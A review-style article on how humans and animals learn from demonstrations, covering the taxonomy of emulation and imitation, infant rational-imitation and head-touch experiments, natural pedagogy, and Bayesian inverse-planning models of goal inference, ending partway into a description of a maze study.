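# Goal emulation and action copying in human and animal social learning

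## What a learner can take from a demonstration

Social learning is learning that depends on watching another individual, interacting with one, or coming across what one has left behind, such as a scent mark or an opened nut. Psychologists and biologists have studied it formally since the 1890s, and much of their work distinguishes copying a demonstrator's movements from working out the demonstrator's goal and reaching it another way. In 1896 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan made a similar distinction between reproducing an action and reproducing its result, and noted that people commonly call both imitation. Researchers now distinguish many more ways of learning from a demonstration, and disputes over whether children, apes or pigeons "imitate" are often about which of these an experiment has ruled out.

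Developmental psychologists often use puzzle boxes to study what children learn by watching. For example, an adult demonstrator taps the top of a box twice with a stick, slides open a small door in the front and takes out a sticker. A four-year-old who has been watching then taps the box, slides the door and takes a sticker too. The similarity between their actions doesn't show what the child learned. The child may have learned only that the box is worth handling, or that the door slides, that stickers come out of the box, or that the adult wanted one. The child may instead have learned the movements themselves, including the grip on the stick, the two taps and the sideways push.

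### From noticing the box to copying the hand

At the least, a demonstrator draws the learner's attention to something. When that is a place, researchers call the effect local enhancement. Ducks in a pen may ignore a hole big enough to escape through unless they are near another duck as it leaves. Zentall, in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, takes this example from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and asks whether a ball rolling through the hole would have had the same effect. In stimulus enhancement, the learner's attention is drawn to every object of the same kind as the demonstrator's. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, describes an experiment from the 1930s in which two monkeys sat in adjacent cages with identical sets of objects. One chose an object while the other watched, and the watcher then tended to choose the same kind from its own set. With either kind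 of enhancement, the learner finds out the rest alone. A child whose attention had been drawn to the door of the puzzle box would still have to discover, by fiddling, that it slides.

In observational conditioning, the learner associates an object with something good or bad that accompanies it in the demonstration. Laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes watched a wild-born monkey react with fear to one, and afterwards feared snakes even with no other monkey present. They did not learn to fear a flower through the same procedure. Pleasant associations can form too. Heyes cites an experiment in which pigeons saw another bird pierce the red spot on a paper-covered box and eat the grain inside. They later pierced their own paper sooner, and with fewer pecks, than pigeons that had seen only the piercing or only the eating.

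A learner can also pick up a fact about how things work. This is called affordance learning (an affordance is something an object allows one to do with it). The clearest example is in Tennie, Call and Tomasello's *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (2010). A peanut lay out of reach in a cylinder, and adding water would float it up. Some chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee spit water into the cylinder, and others watched a human pour water in. Zentall reports that the animals that had watched the pouring were just as likely to spit as those that had watched the spitting. They cannot have copied the spitting, because they had not seen it, but they could use the fact that water brings the peanut up.

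Result emulation is close to this, but the learner sets out to reproduce a particular change in the world. The bonobo Kanzi watched a person strike flakes off a stone and use them to cut a cord and release food. He began by knocking one stone against another in a similar way and got rather poor flakes. Then he took to making flakes by smashing a large stone on the ground, and later by throwing one stone at another, though nobody had demonstrated either technique.

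A learner who emulates a goal, rather than just a result, treats the demonstrator as wanting something. When the demonstrator succeeds, the goal and the result are the same, so researchers use failed demonstrations to tell the two kinds of emulation apart. As *The direct perception hypothesis* recounts, 18-month-olds who see an incomplete or failed action go on to complete it, although they have seen no finished result to reproduce. But Huang, Heyes and Charman found in 2002 that young children did as well after seeing only how the objects looked at the start and end of the demonstration, so the objects alone may suggest what to do with them.

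In mimicry, the learner copies movements without understanding their purpose. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes a juvenile chimpanzee that acted out nut cracking while it watched an older animal crack nuts, at times almost in synchrony. The juvenile had no hammer or nut, so it cannot have been trying to produce the result, but it is impossible to tell whether it understood what the movements were for.

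Action copying, or imitation in the strict sense, means reproducing the form of the demonstrator's movements. Heyes considers good evidence of it in animals rare, and her example is a study of budgerigars by Galef, Manzig and Field (1986). The birds watched another budgerigar remove a flat cover from a food dish with its beak or its feet, and then mostly used the same body part they had seen it use.

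Several of these processes can happen at once. A single act by a demonstrator may draw a child's attention to the box, lead the child to associate it with something pleasant, and show a technique, and the child may benefit from all three.

### Goals, actions and results

In *Three sources of information in social learning*, Call and Carpenter (2002) suggested sorting the list by which information the learner used. A demonstration carries information about the demonstrator's goal, the actions, and the results in the world. These usually occur together, but an experimenter can separate them. A failed attempt shows the actions and hints at the goal, but has no result. A ghost display, in which the box opens with nobody seen to touch it, shows results without actions. An accident shows actions and a result that nobody intended.

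Sorted in this way, the categories look as follows.

| Category | Goal | Actions | Results | The child at the puzzle box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and stimulus enhancement | no | no | no | goes to the box and explores |
| Observational conditioning | no | only as a signal of good or bad | as something good or bad that goes with the object | likes the box because the adult did well out of it |
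| Affordance learning | no | no | as a fact about the object | knows that the door slides |
| Result emulation | no | no | yes | gets the door open by any means |
| Goal emulation | yes | no | helpful, not required | gets a sticker, even if the adult failed to |
| Mimicry | no | yes | no | taps and pushes with no end in view |
| Action copying | disputed | yes | usually | taps twice and slides the door with the adult's grip |

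The last row is marked "disputed" because researchers disagree about what counts as imitative learning. Michael Tomasello, whose work on chimpanzees did much to popularize the term emulation, reserves imitative learning for cases in which the learner takes in both the action and its goal. Other researchers require only that the form of the action match, and under that looser definition mimicry is one kind of action copying.

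### Matching a seen movement to one's own

To copy an action, an observer has to turn what it perceives into its own movements, which is known as the correspondence problem. The problem is mild when learners can compare the two performances through the same sense. A young songbird hears both an older bird and itself, so it can bring its own song closer to what it heard, which is why Zentall treats birdsong as a special case. Clapping and kicking a ball are also fairly easy to copy, because learners can watch their own limbs. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, calls such actions transparent and contrasts them with opaque ones, like making a face or hitting a drum overhead, which people cannot see themselves perform. A small child who copies an adult by walking with hands clasped behind the back has managed an opaque match, because the child can see the adult's hands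 but not their own.

A robot whose arm has more or fewer joints than a person's cannot copy the person's movements joint by joint, but it may still wave recognizably. Even two people never have exactly the same body or stand in exactly the same place. Every copy therefore matches the demonstration only at some level of detail, and whether a learner "copied the action" depends partly on how much detail the experimenter compares.

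Psychologists have traditionally explained how children solve the problem for opaque actions by crediting them with the ability to take another person's point of view, an idea that goes back to Jean Piaget. Zentall thinks this unlikely, since children do not show that ability before about three, whereas Japanese quail, pigeons and marmosets can match actions of this sort. Heyes and Elizabeth Ray have proposed a simpler explanation, that an individual who repeatedly sees an action while performing it comes to associate the sight with the movement. This fits Heyes's wider argument, in *What's Social About Social Learning?*, against the assumption that social learning depends on special-purpose mental modules. Subiaul disagrees, at least for some tasks. He holds that imitation is a mosaic of mechanisms, some general and some specialized for particular kinds of content such as new gestures or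 tool use.

Custance and colleagues trained two young chimpanzees to copy on command and then showed them actions directed at their own bodies. The chimpanzees matched nearly half of the actions, and did as well on those they could not see themselves perform as on those they could. So an ape can copy an action without seeing itself perform it. But these two had been trained in copying five days a week for several months, and an associative theorist could attribute the skill to that training.

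### The two-action test

Many processes can produce matching behavior, so researchers want an experiment in which only action copying predicts a match. They usually use the two-action test, in which two groups of observers see the same object changed in the same way, but the demonstrator uses a different action for each group. Any difference in how the groups later act must then come from the action they saw, because everything else was the same.

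In a hypothetical experiment, 60 pigeons each get access to a treadle, a small metal plate near the floor that delivers food when pushed down. Twenty have watched another bird peck the treadle, 20 have watched one step on it, and 20 have watched one sit idle beside it. Two birds operate the treadle in the group that watched an idle bird, compared with 14 in each of the other groups.

If pecks make up 70 percent of responses in both groups, those 28 birds have learned something from watching but have not copied the action. They may have learned that the treadle is interesting, or that pushing it down produces food. The two-action test cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the experimenter needs another group that watches a bird touch the treadle without moving it or getting food. If this group does as well as the others, enhancement is enough to explain the learning. If it does worse,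 seeing the result mattered, which points toward result emulation, although observational conditioning (learning that the treadle goes with food) would produce the same difference.

Suppose that pecks make up 85 percent of responses among pigeons that saw pecking and 45 percent among pigeons that saw stepping. That 40-point gap is evidence of action copying, even though the second group still pecked nearly half the time. Pigeons like to peck, and real studies of birds typically find both responses in both groups, with each group performing the action it saw more often than the other group does.

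Zentall, Sutton and Sherburne used this design in *True Imitative Learning in Pigeons* (1996), and their observers tended to work the treadle as their demonstrators had. The researchers stressed that either action had the same effect, lowering the treadle and bringing food. *Can Imitation in Pigeons be Explained by Local Enhancement*, by Kaiser, Zentall and Galef, examines whether the demonstration only drew the birds to the treadle, where they then discovered pecking or stepping by trial and error. Zentall notes that birds with no demonstrator, or with one that was merely present, very rarely made either response, so discovery by chance looks improbable.

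Many experiments called two-action tests provide weaker evidence that animals copy actions. Rats that see another rat push a pole to the left tend to push it left, but they may have learned only which way the pole moves. The same objection applies to an experiment in which chimpanzees watched others open a box either by poking a bolt through or by twisting and pulling it out, since the bolt moved differently in the two demonstrations. Zentall reserves the term "two-action test" for designs in which the object moves identically, and calls the other kind a bidirectional control.

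Even in the clean version of the test, a positive result shows only that watching can lead a pigeon to direct a familiar action at a new object. It does not show that a bird can acquire a movement it could not make before, because pigeons already peck and step all day. Zentall accepts this limit and replaces the old requirement of novelty with a more practical one, that the behavior be improbable without the demonstration. Subiaul gives more weight to the difference between familiar and new actions. He argues that apes copy familiar actions quite well but copy new ones poorly compared with children, and that a test built on familiar actions will miss this.

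### Where the taxonomists disagree

The results of an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues published in 1987 can be interpreted in more than one way. Chimpanzees that watched another chimpanzee rake in food with a stick became rakers more often than chimpanzees that had not watched, even though the animals without a demonstrator handled the stick just as much. When food lay trapped at the edge of the platform, however, the demonstrator used a two-step technique that the watchers failed to learn. Tomasello and colleagues concluded that the watchers had learned what a stick is good for, and in 1990 Tomasello called this emulation. The psychologist David Wood had used the word in a slightly different sense in 1989, for children who reach an end they have been shown by means they have not seen. The chimpanzees did not fit that description well, since they failed to get the trapped food. Another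 possible interpretation is that they copied the stick's movement, but only crudely, as a general raking motion.

That last reading raises the question of where an action ends. For Tomasello, an emulator learns about the environment and an imitator learns about behavior, so the action includes only the movements of the demonstrator's body. Andrew Whiten has questioned this boundary. Copying the path of a hammer may draw on much the same processes as copying the path of a fist, and if so, copying an object's movement should be grouped with imitation rather than with other kinds of emulation. Zentall doubts that emulation should count as social learning at all, because a learner can find out how a screen slides or a bolt turns without a demonstrator.

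Whiten and Ham (1992), in *On the Nature and Evolution of Imitation in the Animal Kingdom*, reappraised a century of research in light of the growing number of processes by which one animal can come to act like another. They defined imitation as copying some part of the form of an action, and they called all emulation goal emulation. Later schemes separated out result emulation because a learner can want the food behind a door without having any view about what the demonstrator wanted.

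Researchers still disagree about whether emulation requires reading intentions. They first proposed that it does not, because the visible result is enough to work from. *The direct perception hypothesis* challenges this view, citing infants who complete failed actions and findings that 14-month-olds and human-reared chimpanzees emulate more often when they can see why the demonstrator moved as he did. The paper also argues that exact copying should be easier than emulation, although many psychologists consider imitation harder and therefore rarer. An imitator can see both the demonstrator's movements and their outcome, whereas an emulator has to find a means that nobody has shown. Which is easier depends largely on whether it is harder to translate a seen movement into one's own body or to find another way to reach the goal, and that may well vary with the task.

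Heyes objects to defining imitation in terms of intentions. By the early 1990s many authors defined it as copying through a "goal-directed" process. She points out that nobody can observe such a process and nobody had specified what behavior would reveal it, so almost every reported case of animal imitation was dismissed when someone suggested that a simpler process might explain it. Worse, the definition made the mechanism seem already understood. She proposed classifying social learning by what the demonstration exposes the observer to, as researchers already do for nonsocial learning in animals. In enhancement, the observer is exposed to a single stimulus; in observational conditioning, to a relation between two stimuli; and in observational learning, to a relation between the demonstrator's response and a reward or punishment. Imitation is then the special case in which an observer sees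 a response bring something good and produces a new behavior of the same form. Experiments would have to determine whether the observer has goals in mind.

Under her scheme, watching a demonstration can make a learner less likely to match it, a possibility the other schemes tend to obscure. In one of her own experiments, rats that had learned to push a joystick in one direction for food watched another rat push it and get no food. When their own pushes then stopped producing food, the rats that had seen the demonstrator push in the direction they had learned gave up soonest. They had learned about an action and its outcome, and this discouraged them from repeating the action.

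Researchers want different things from a taxonomy, which is part of the difficulty. In *Evolutionary perspectives on imitation*, Caldwell and Whiten identify at least three theoretical starting points in the field. Some researchers trace the ancestry of human abilities, some use animals as simpler stand-ins for people, and some ask what social learning does for a species in its own habitat. A biologist in the last group may care only that a fish found the gap in a barrier and reached the food, not whether it did so by enhancement or imitation.

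### Rational imitation and overimitation

Rational imitation is copying an odd action only if nothing in the demonstrator's situation explains it. In *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues trace the term to the finding that 14-month-olds tend not to copy an awkward method when they can see a reason for it, such as the demonstrator's hands being full. An infant who copies selectively in this way treats an unexplained odd action as informative.

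Overimitation, a term Lyons, Young and Keil introduced in 2007, means copying actions that the learner could see are unnecessary for the evident goal. A child who copies the taps on the puzzle box is overimitating if the box is transparent, because the child can see that the stick touches nothing that matters. If the box is opaque, the taps might work a hidden catch, and Hoehl and colleagues would class copying them as learning about how the object functions. The opaque box is a case of causal opacity, in which the observer cannot see whether or how a step contributes.

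They also separate overimitation from copying a method that works but is clumsy, such as operating a lamp with one's head or opening a box with a stick when a finger would do. The simplest check is to leave the step out. The door still opens without the tap, but the lamp stays off without the push of the head unless the learner substitutes another action. Hoehl and colleagues use faithful imitation as the umbrella term for both, and they note that studies sometimes add the two together. In 2009, for example, Over and Carpenter gave each child a single score that combined choosing the demonstrator's tool, copying an irrelevant action and performing the relevant ones. The two behaviors do seem related, since Yu and Kushnir found in 2016 that children who do more of one tend to do more of the other. But using a stick does open the box, so an explanation of why children copy that method may not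 explain why they copy the taps.

Hoehl and colleagues are explicit that a learner overimitates only relative to an assumed aim, typically getting the reward out. If a child takes the aim to be doing the task the way this adult does it, the taps are part of the aim and are not superfluous. The label "overimitation" also does not guarantee action copying in the strict sense. Hoehl and colleagues point out that laboratories score it differently. Some use a yes-or-no score, others count repetitions or calculate a proportion, and researchers must also decide how to score a step that a child performs only in part. A yes-or-no score for each irrelevant step does not show whether the child's movements had the same form as the demonstrator's. A child who raps the box with a knuckle where the adult used a stick may count as an overimitator in one laboratory and not in another.

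## The view that infants infer the goal and choose their own means

To imitate rationally, a learner needs some idea of what a sensible person would have done. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have argued since the 1990s that infants have such an idea by about their first birthday. Under their principle of rational action, an observer expects an agent to pursue its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. An infant watching a demonstrator would then work out the goal, judge the method against the demonstrator's circumstances, and choose a method that suits its own circumstances. On this view, infants copy an odd movement only when they have reason to think it is the better way to get the result.

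### Expecting the short way round

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely describe the principle as a relation between an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation. Anyone who knows two of the three can infer the third. Suppose a man is crossing a yard to a gate, with a flower bed in between. Someone who sees the gate and the bed can predict that he will walk round the bed. If a wall hides the ground, someone who sees him swerve on his way to the gate can guess that something is in his path. Someone who sees the bed and the swerve, but not the gate, can guess roughly where he is heading.

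Gergely, Csibra and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants reason like this by showing 12-month-olds an animation of a small ball repeatedly jumping over a rectangle to reach a larger ball. They then removed the rectangle and showed either the same jump, now over nothing, or a straight path to the larger ball. Infants usually look longer at new events, but these infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path. Wik (2021) reports in *Teleological Stance* that a control group, for whom the rectangle had never been in the way, looked about equally at both events, as if they had formed no expectation about an agent that wasn't efficient to begin with. In a later version, 9-month-olds behaved like the 12-month-olds, but 6-month-olds did not.

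Wik pooled 15 papers of this kind, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. When the agent had first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. In the control conditions, looking times did not differ reliably. Wik also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

Gergely and Csibra at first thought the infants were attributing intentions to the ball. By 1997 they had accepted that a simpler explanation was enough. An infant could relate the path, the obstacle and the end point without thinking about what the ball wants or believes. They call this the teleological stance. If they are right, an infant could infer a demonstrator's goal, and act on it, before having much idea that other people have minds.

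### Finishing what an adult only tried to do

Looking times show what infants expect, but not what they would do themselves. Seven-month-olds who see an adult reach for one of two toys tend to choose the same toy when their turn comes. They choose at random if the adult merely touched the toy with the back of the hand. Chung, Filippi and Woodward, who summarize these results in *Infant action understanding* (2024), taught 9-month-olds to pull in a toy with a cane. The training made the infants better at identifying which toy an adult with a cane was after, particularly those who had started with weaker skills of this sort. So infants' grasp of goals seems to depend partly on what they can do themselves, not only on a general expectation of efficiency.

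A harder test is whether a child can act on a goal that nobody has reached. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of 10, with five toys built in his laboratory. One group saw an adult complete an action with each toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart or pressing a button with a stick. A second group saw the adult try and fail three times with each toy. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then off the other, and the stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then above. He did not indicate failure through words or facial expressions. The other two groups were controls, used to measure how often children would produce the actions without seeing them done or attempted.

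Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the actions about as often as children who had seen successful ones. A child copying the adult's movements would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same path as the adult's hand, and children who watched it did not go on to produce the intended act. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate things, in terms of goals and intentions. Huang, Heyes and Charman suggested that the toys themselves may show children what to do with them. The second experiment is some evidence against this, since the device made the same movements, but it is not conclusive, because a machine differs from a person in more ways than in lacking intentions.

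Meltzoff's conclusion seems to clash with the result from the animated balls, which were also inanimate. The two could be reconciled if infants recognize goals at a younger age when they see them achieved. Wik describes a study by Brandone and Wellman in which infants watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was gone, 10- and 12-month-olds expected a direct reach whether or not the person had got the ball. Eight-month-olds expected it only if the person had succeeded. Infants may begin to complete other people's failed actions later still, since Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, note that the failed-attempts result has been replicated at 18 months but not at 12.

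### When the manner is the goal

If infants reproduce goals, they should copy an action closely when the action itself looks like the goal. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello showed infants an adult making a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. Infants who saw the mouse end up in a toy house usually just put it in the house, without the hopping or the noises. Infants who saw it stop where there was no house copied both the hopping and the noises.

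The adult's action was the same with or without the house. Carpenter and colleagues think that when there was a house, the infants took the adult's goal to be getting the mouse into it, and so treated the hopping as only one way of doing that. Without a house, the hopping was the only thing the adult could have been trying to do. A skeptic could answer that a toy house is interesting and distracts infants from the hopping.

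Schwier and colleagues' own experiment is less open to this objection, because the endpoint was present for every infant. An adult used a particular action to make a toy animal reach it, either when a barrier blocked the straightforward way or when the way was clear and there was no visible reason for the action. Twelve-month-olds copied the action more often when the way had been clear.

### The head-touch experiments

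The best-known evidence for the view began as a study of memory. Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, showed 14-month-olds six actions with six objects. In one, an adult leaned forward from the waist and touched a translucent panel with his forehead, which lit a bulb inside. The infants could not handle the objects until they came back a week later. Eight of the 12 who had seen the head touch did it themselves, and none of the 24 control infants did. Meltzoff had disconnected the light for the second visit so that it could not prompt them.

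This is odd because infants can easily press a panel with a hand. Tomasello explained it by proposing that infants identify with adults, so an infant who has the adult's goal also adopts the adult's way of reaching it. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suspected that infants were instead reacting to the fact that Meltzoff's demonstrator had his hands free and did not use them.

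The experimenters tested 27 infants aged 14 months in two visits a week apart. The demonstrator acted cold, asked for a blanket and put it round her shoulders. She left her hands free for 13 infants and held the blanket closed with both hands for the other 14. She then lit a touch-sensitive lamp with her forehead three times. At the second visit, each infant had 20 seconds with the lamp, and the experimenters counted a head touch if the infant's head touched the lamp or came within 10 centimeters of it.

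Nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied the head touch, or 69 percent. Only three of the 14 who had seen occupied hands did so, or 21 percent. (The 2001 report prints 75 and 27 percent, but the counts it gives elsewhere, and its test statistic, fit the lower figures, which the published version of 2002 also uses.)

To explain the difference, Gergely and colleagues propose that infants in both groups see the lamp light up and take that as the goal. The infants also expect the demonstrator to reach it in the most efficient way available to her, which would normally be to use a hand. When her hands are holding a blanket, using her head is the best she can do, and the blanket fully explains her choice. The infants have no blanket to hold, so that reason doesn't apply to them and they can use a hand.

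When the demonstrator's hands are free, she has no apparent reason to use her head. An infant who still assumes that she is acting efficiently must infer that using the head has some advantage that isn't visible. Since the infant's hands are also free, that advantage should apply to the infant too, so using the head is worth trying. The infant therefore uses the assumption of efficiency both to interpret the demonstrator's action and to choose its own.

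Forgetting does not explain the low rate of copying in the blanket group. Six of the 11 infants who didn't copy pointed at the demonstrator, often smiling or giggling, which suggests that they remembered her performance well enough and chose not to repeat it.

Every infant in both groups touched the lamp with a hand at least once, and the lamp lit whenever they did. Nine of the 12 who used their heads used a hand first, so most of the infants who supposedly reasoned that the head must be better had just found that the hand worked. Gergely and colleagues suggested that these infants might have been trying to discover the advantage of using the head, or reminding the demonstrator of her funny trick. The groups were also small, and rival explanations based on infants' balance or attention have since appeared. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants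 Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference between the two conditions.

### Natural pedagogy

Two of the original researchers, Király and Gergely, came to find their first explanation unsatisfactory. In 2013, they and Csibra pointed out that it had made the principle of rational action impossible to refute, because infants who didn't copy the head touch were taken to be choosing efficient means, and those who did were taken to be assuming that it had a hidden efficiency.

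Their new account adds a theory that Csibra and Gergely call natural pedagogy. Adults often use ostensive cues, such as eye contact or the child's name, to show that a demonstration is meant for the child. According to the theory, these cues lead infants to expect to learn something new and relevant. This helps them learn things they could never work out by looking for the efficient option, because much of what a culture passes on is causally opaque or conventional. Király and colleagues give the example of cutlery, since eating with the hands is easier and children prefer it.

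In their reinterpretation of the head touch, infants in both groups learn that touching the lamp lights it. If the demonstrator is holding a blanket, using her head is just an efficient way to touch the lamp, and there is nothing more to learn. If her hands are free, efficiency does not explain why she uses her head, and because she is plainly showing them something, infants conclude that this object is to be touched with the head. They then reproduce both things they have learned, pressing the lamp with a hand and then touching it with the head. This explains the hand-then-head sequence, which the earlier explanation had trouble accounting for.

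To test the account, Király and colleagues ran the experiment again with 69 infants aged 14 months. About half of the infants got the usual treatment, in which the demonstrator called the infant's name and made eye contact between head touches. The rest were playing with a parent on the floor about two meters away when the demonstrator came in, performed the same actions and left without looking at or speaking to them. A buzzer drew the infants' attention, and a hidden light signaled to the demonstrator when they were watching. All the infants got the lamp 10 minutes later.

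| Demonstration | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands holding blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Not addressed to the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

The effect of the blanket appeared only when the demonstrator addressed the infant. Without ostensive cues, the difference was slightly reversed and not significant. Infants' looking times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the ignored infants apparently watched as closely as the others.

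The totals are harder for natural pedagogy to explain. In total, 15 of 34 infants copied the head touch when the demonstrator addressed them, and 13 of 35 did when she ignored them. Ostensive cues changed which infants copied much more than how many did. If infants learn an arbitrary method only from demonstrations meant for them, it isn't clear why more than a third of the ignored infants copied the head touch.

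Some of the infants who used their heads may just have been exploring the lamp. Király and colleagues recorded the first head touch of each of these 28 infants, and only three used the forehead. Ten used the mouth, as fourteen-month-olds often do with objects, four used the nose and three a cheek, while the other eight came close without touching the lamp. Exploration is unlikely to account for most of the head touches, though. In a second experiment, the demonstrator addressed the infants but stopped about two centimeters short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and only one of 14 infants then used the head. Apparently infants need to see what an action achieves before they will adopt it, even when someone is clearly showing it to them.

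Infants who touch a lamp with their mouths after seeing someone use her forehead aren't copying the form of her movement. Király and colleagues conclude that these infants are emulating a sub-goal, something like "head meets lamp," and using whatever movement achieves it. So the behavior mostly isn't action copying in the strict sense, although researchers call it rational imitation.

In their second experiment, Király and colleagues also tested whether infants copy to please the demonstrator. A week after an ordinary hands-free demonstration, nine of 13 infants used their heads when she was in the room, and nine of 18 did when only a parent was there. The difference was not significant, which the researchers take as evidence that infants copy to learn. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate effect of her presence, but half of the infants copied even when she was absent.

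If infants treat demonstrations as lessons in how their own community does things, it should matter to them who is demonstrating. In 2013 Buttelmann and colleagues found that 14-month-olds who watched videos were more likely to copy the head touch from someone who spoke their own language. In 2015 Howard and colleagues found the same preference in 19-month-olds with videos, but not with a live demonstrator. They suggested that a live adult excites infants so much that they find it hard not to copy.

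Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, tried again with live demonstrators and 48 Hungarian infants of about 18 months. Sixteen infants heard an adult tell a story in Hungarian, and another 16 heard one in Turkish. The adult then silently demonstrated the head touch with her hands free, smiling and looking at the infant, and left the room. The remaining 16 infants got the lamp without a story or a demonstration. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had heard Hungarian copied the head touch, compared with four of the 16 who had heard Turkish. Two of the 16 who had seen no demonstration also used their heads, so the demonstration may not have made the infants who heard Turkish any more likely to do so.

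A different adult spoke each language, so the infants may have been responding to the person as well as the language, although the two adults looked fairly similar and had both played with the infants beforehand. The experiment supports the idea that infants are choosy about whom they learn from. Because both adults kept their hands free throughout, it does not test whether infants consider a demonstrator's reasons for using an odd method.

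## Bayesian models of how people infer goals from actions

Gergely and Csibra stated the principle of rational action in words. Their statement leaves unclear how much an odd movement should count against the obvious goal, and what an observer should infer about a demonstrator who is only fairly efficient. Cognitive scientists have since built formal models of the same idea that give numerical answers. Most are forms of inverse planning, in which an observer infers a goal by asking which goal would have made the observed action a sensible plan.

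### Running a planner backwards

A planner is any procedure that takes a goal and a situation and works out what to do. A route-finding app, for example, turns a destination and a map into a route. An observer has the opposite problem of working out the destination from the route and the map. One solution is to run the planner on each possible destination and see which ones would have produced the route.

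Usually several goals would have made the action fairly sensible, so the observer has to weigh them. The models do this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The prior is how probable a goal is before the observer sees the action. The likelihood is how probable the action would be if the demonstrator had that goal. Multiplying the two gives each goal a score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action.

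The planner supplies the likelihood. If it always chose the best action, one clumsy step by the demonstrator would permanently rule out the true goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, therefore use a planner that tends to choose better actions but sometimes errs. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp is the exponential function and utility measures how well the action serves the goal. In this rule, called softmax, the number β (beta) sets how reliably the planner chooses the better action. If one of two routes has 2 units less utility than the other, a planner with β of 1 takes the worse route about 12 percent of the time. With β of 0.25 it does so 38 percent of the time, and with β of 3 almost never.

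Baker and colleagues based their model of the observer on the teleological stance, so the model does not separately represent what the demonstrator believes. They leave open whether people infer goals by consulting a theory of how others act or by running their own planning ability in reverse. The second possibility would suit goal emulation well, because learners could use the same ability to infer the demonstrator's goal and then to find their own way of reaching it.

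### What people pay and what they refuse

An observer may also want to know how much the demonstrator wants the goal. The naive utility calculus, which Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, presents as a basis of commonsense psychology, is the assumption that people act to maximize reward minus cost:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the action

The naive utility calculus assumes that people choose actions by weighing rewards against costs. It is "naive" because it is a theory held by ordinary observers, and it may be useful to them even if people don't really act this way. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, add that costs depend on both the person and the situation. For example, reaching a high shelf takes more effort for a short person than for a tall one.

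Separating reward from cost matters because either can explain the same choice. Liu and colleagues mention someone who reaches for an apple but would prefer a banana, though not enough to go and buy one. If the apple takes 1 unit of effort and the banana takes 5, choosing the apple shows only that she doesn't value the banana over 4 units more. If she goes out for the banana, she probably does value it that much more, so the choice that takes more effort is better evidence of what she likes.

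Observers can also learn how much a person values a goal from what he declines to do. If a man walks ten minutes to a café but turns back on another day when the only open café is half an hour away, the reward of coffee to him outweighs the effort of a ten-minute walk but not that of a thirty-minute one. If he had only ever walked the ten minutes, an observer couldn't tell whether he would have walked for an hour. These limits on the reward are approximate if the observer models him as a softmax planner, because he might have misjudged the distance or turned back on a whim.

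### A worked example with the lamp

In the head-touch experiment, a demonstrator lights a lamp with her forehead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a hand lowers her utility by 1, using her head lowers it by 3, and β is 1. The infant considers whether she cares only about the light or also about the manner, in which case using her head adds 4 to her utility. The infant initially gives the second possibility a probability of 0.2. The light is worth the same however she turns it on, so its value doesn't affect the comparison between hand and head.

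If her hands are free and only the light matters, using a hand has a utility of −1 and using the head has −3. Since exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−3) is 0.050, the probability that she uses her head is 0.050 / (0.368 + 0.050), or 0.12. If the manner matters, the bonus raises the utility of using her head to 1. Since exp(1) is 2.718, the probability becomes 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368), or 0.88.

The infant now sees her use her head. The score for "the manner matters" is 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, and the score for "only the light matters" is 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096. The posterior probability that the manner matters is 0.176 / (0.176 + 0.096), or about 0.65.

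If she is holding a blanket with both hands, her head is the only option. Both hypotheses then predict a head touch with probability 1, so seeing one favors neither, and the posterior stays at 0.2. This formalizes Gergely and colleagues' claim that the blanket fully explains her choice.

To predict what the infant will do, suppose that it has the same costs as the demonstrator and would value the bonus as she does. When the demonstrator's hands are free, the expected bonus is 0.65 × 4 = 2.6, so using the head has a utility of −0.4, compared with −1 for a hand. Under the softmax rule, the infant then uses its head about 65 percent of the time. In the blanket condition, the expected bonus is only 0.8, and the rate falls to about 23 percent. Real infants copied at rates of 69 and 21 percent, but the match isn't evidence for the model because other invented numbers would have given other rates.

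The result also depends on how competent the infant thinks the demonstrator is. When β is 0.25, the posterior in the hands-free condition rises only from 0.2 to 0.29, because a careless person might well use her head for no reason.

### Adults judging paths through a maze

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning by showing 16 adults 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was.

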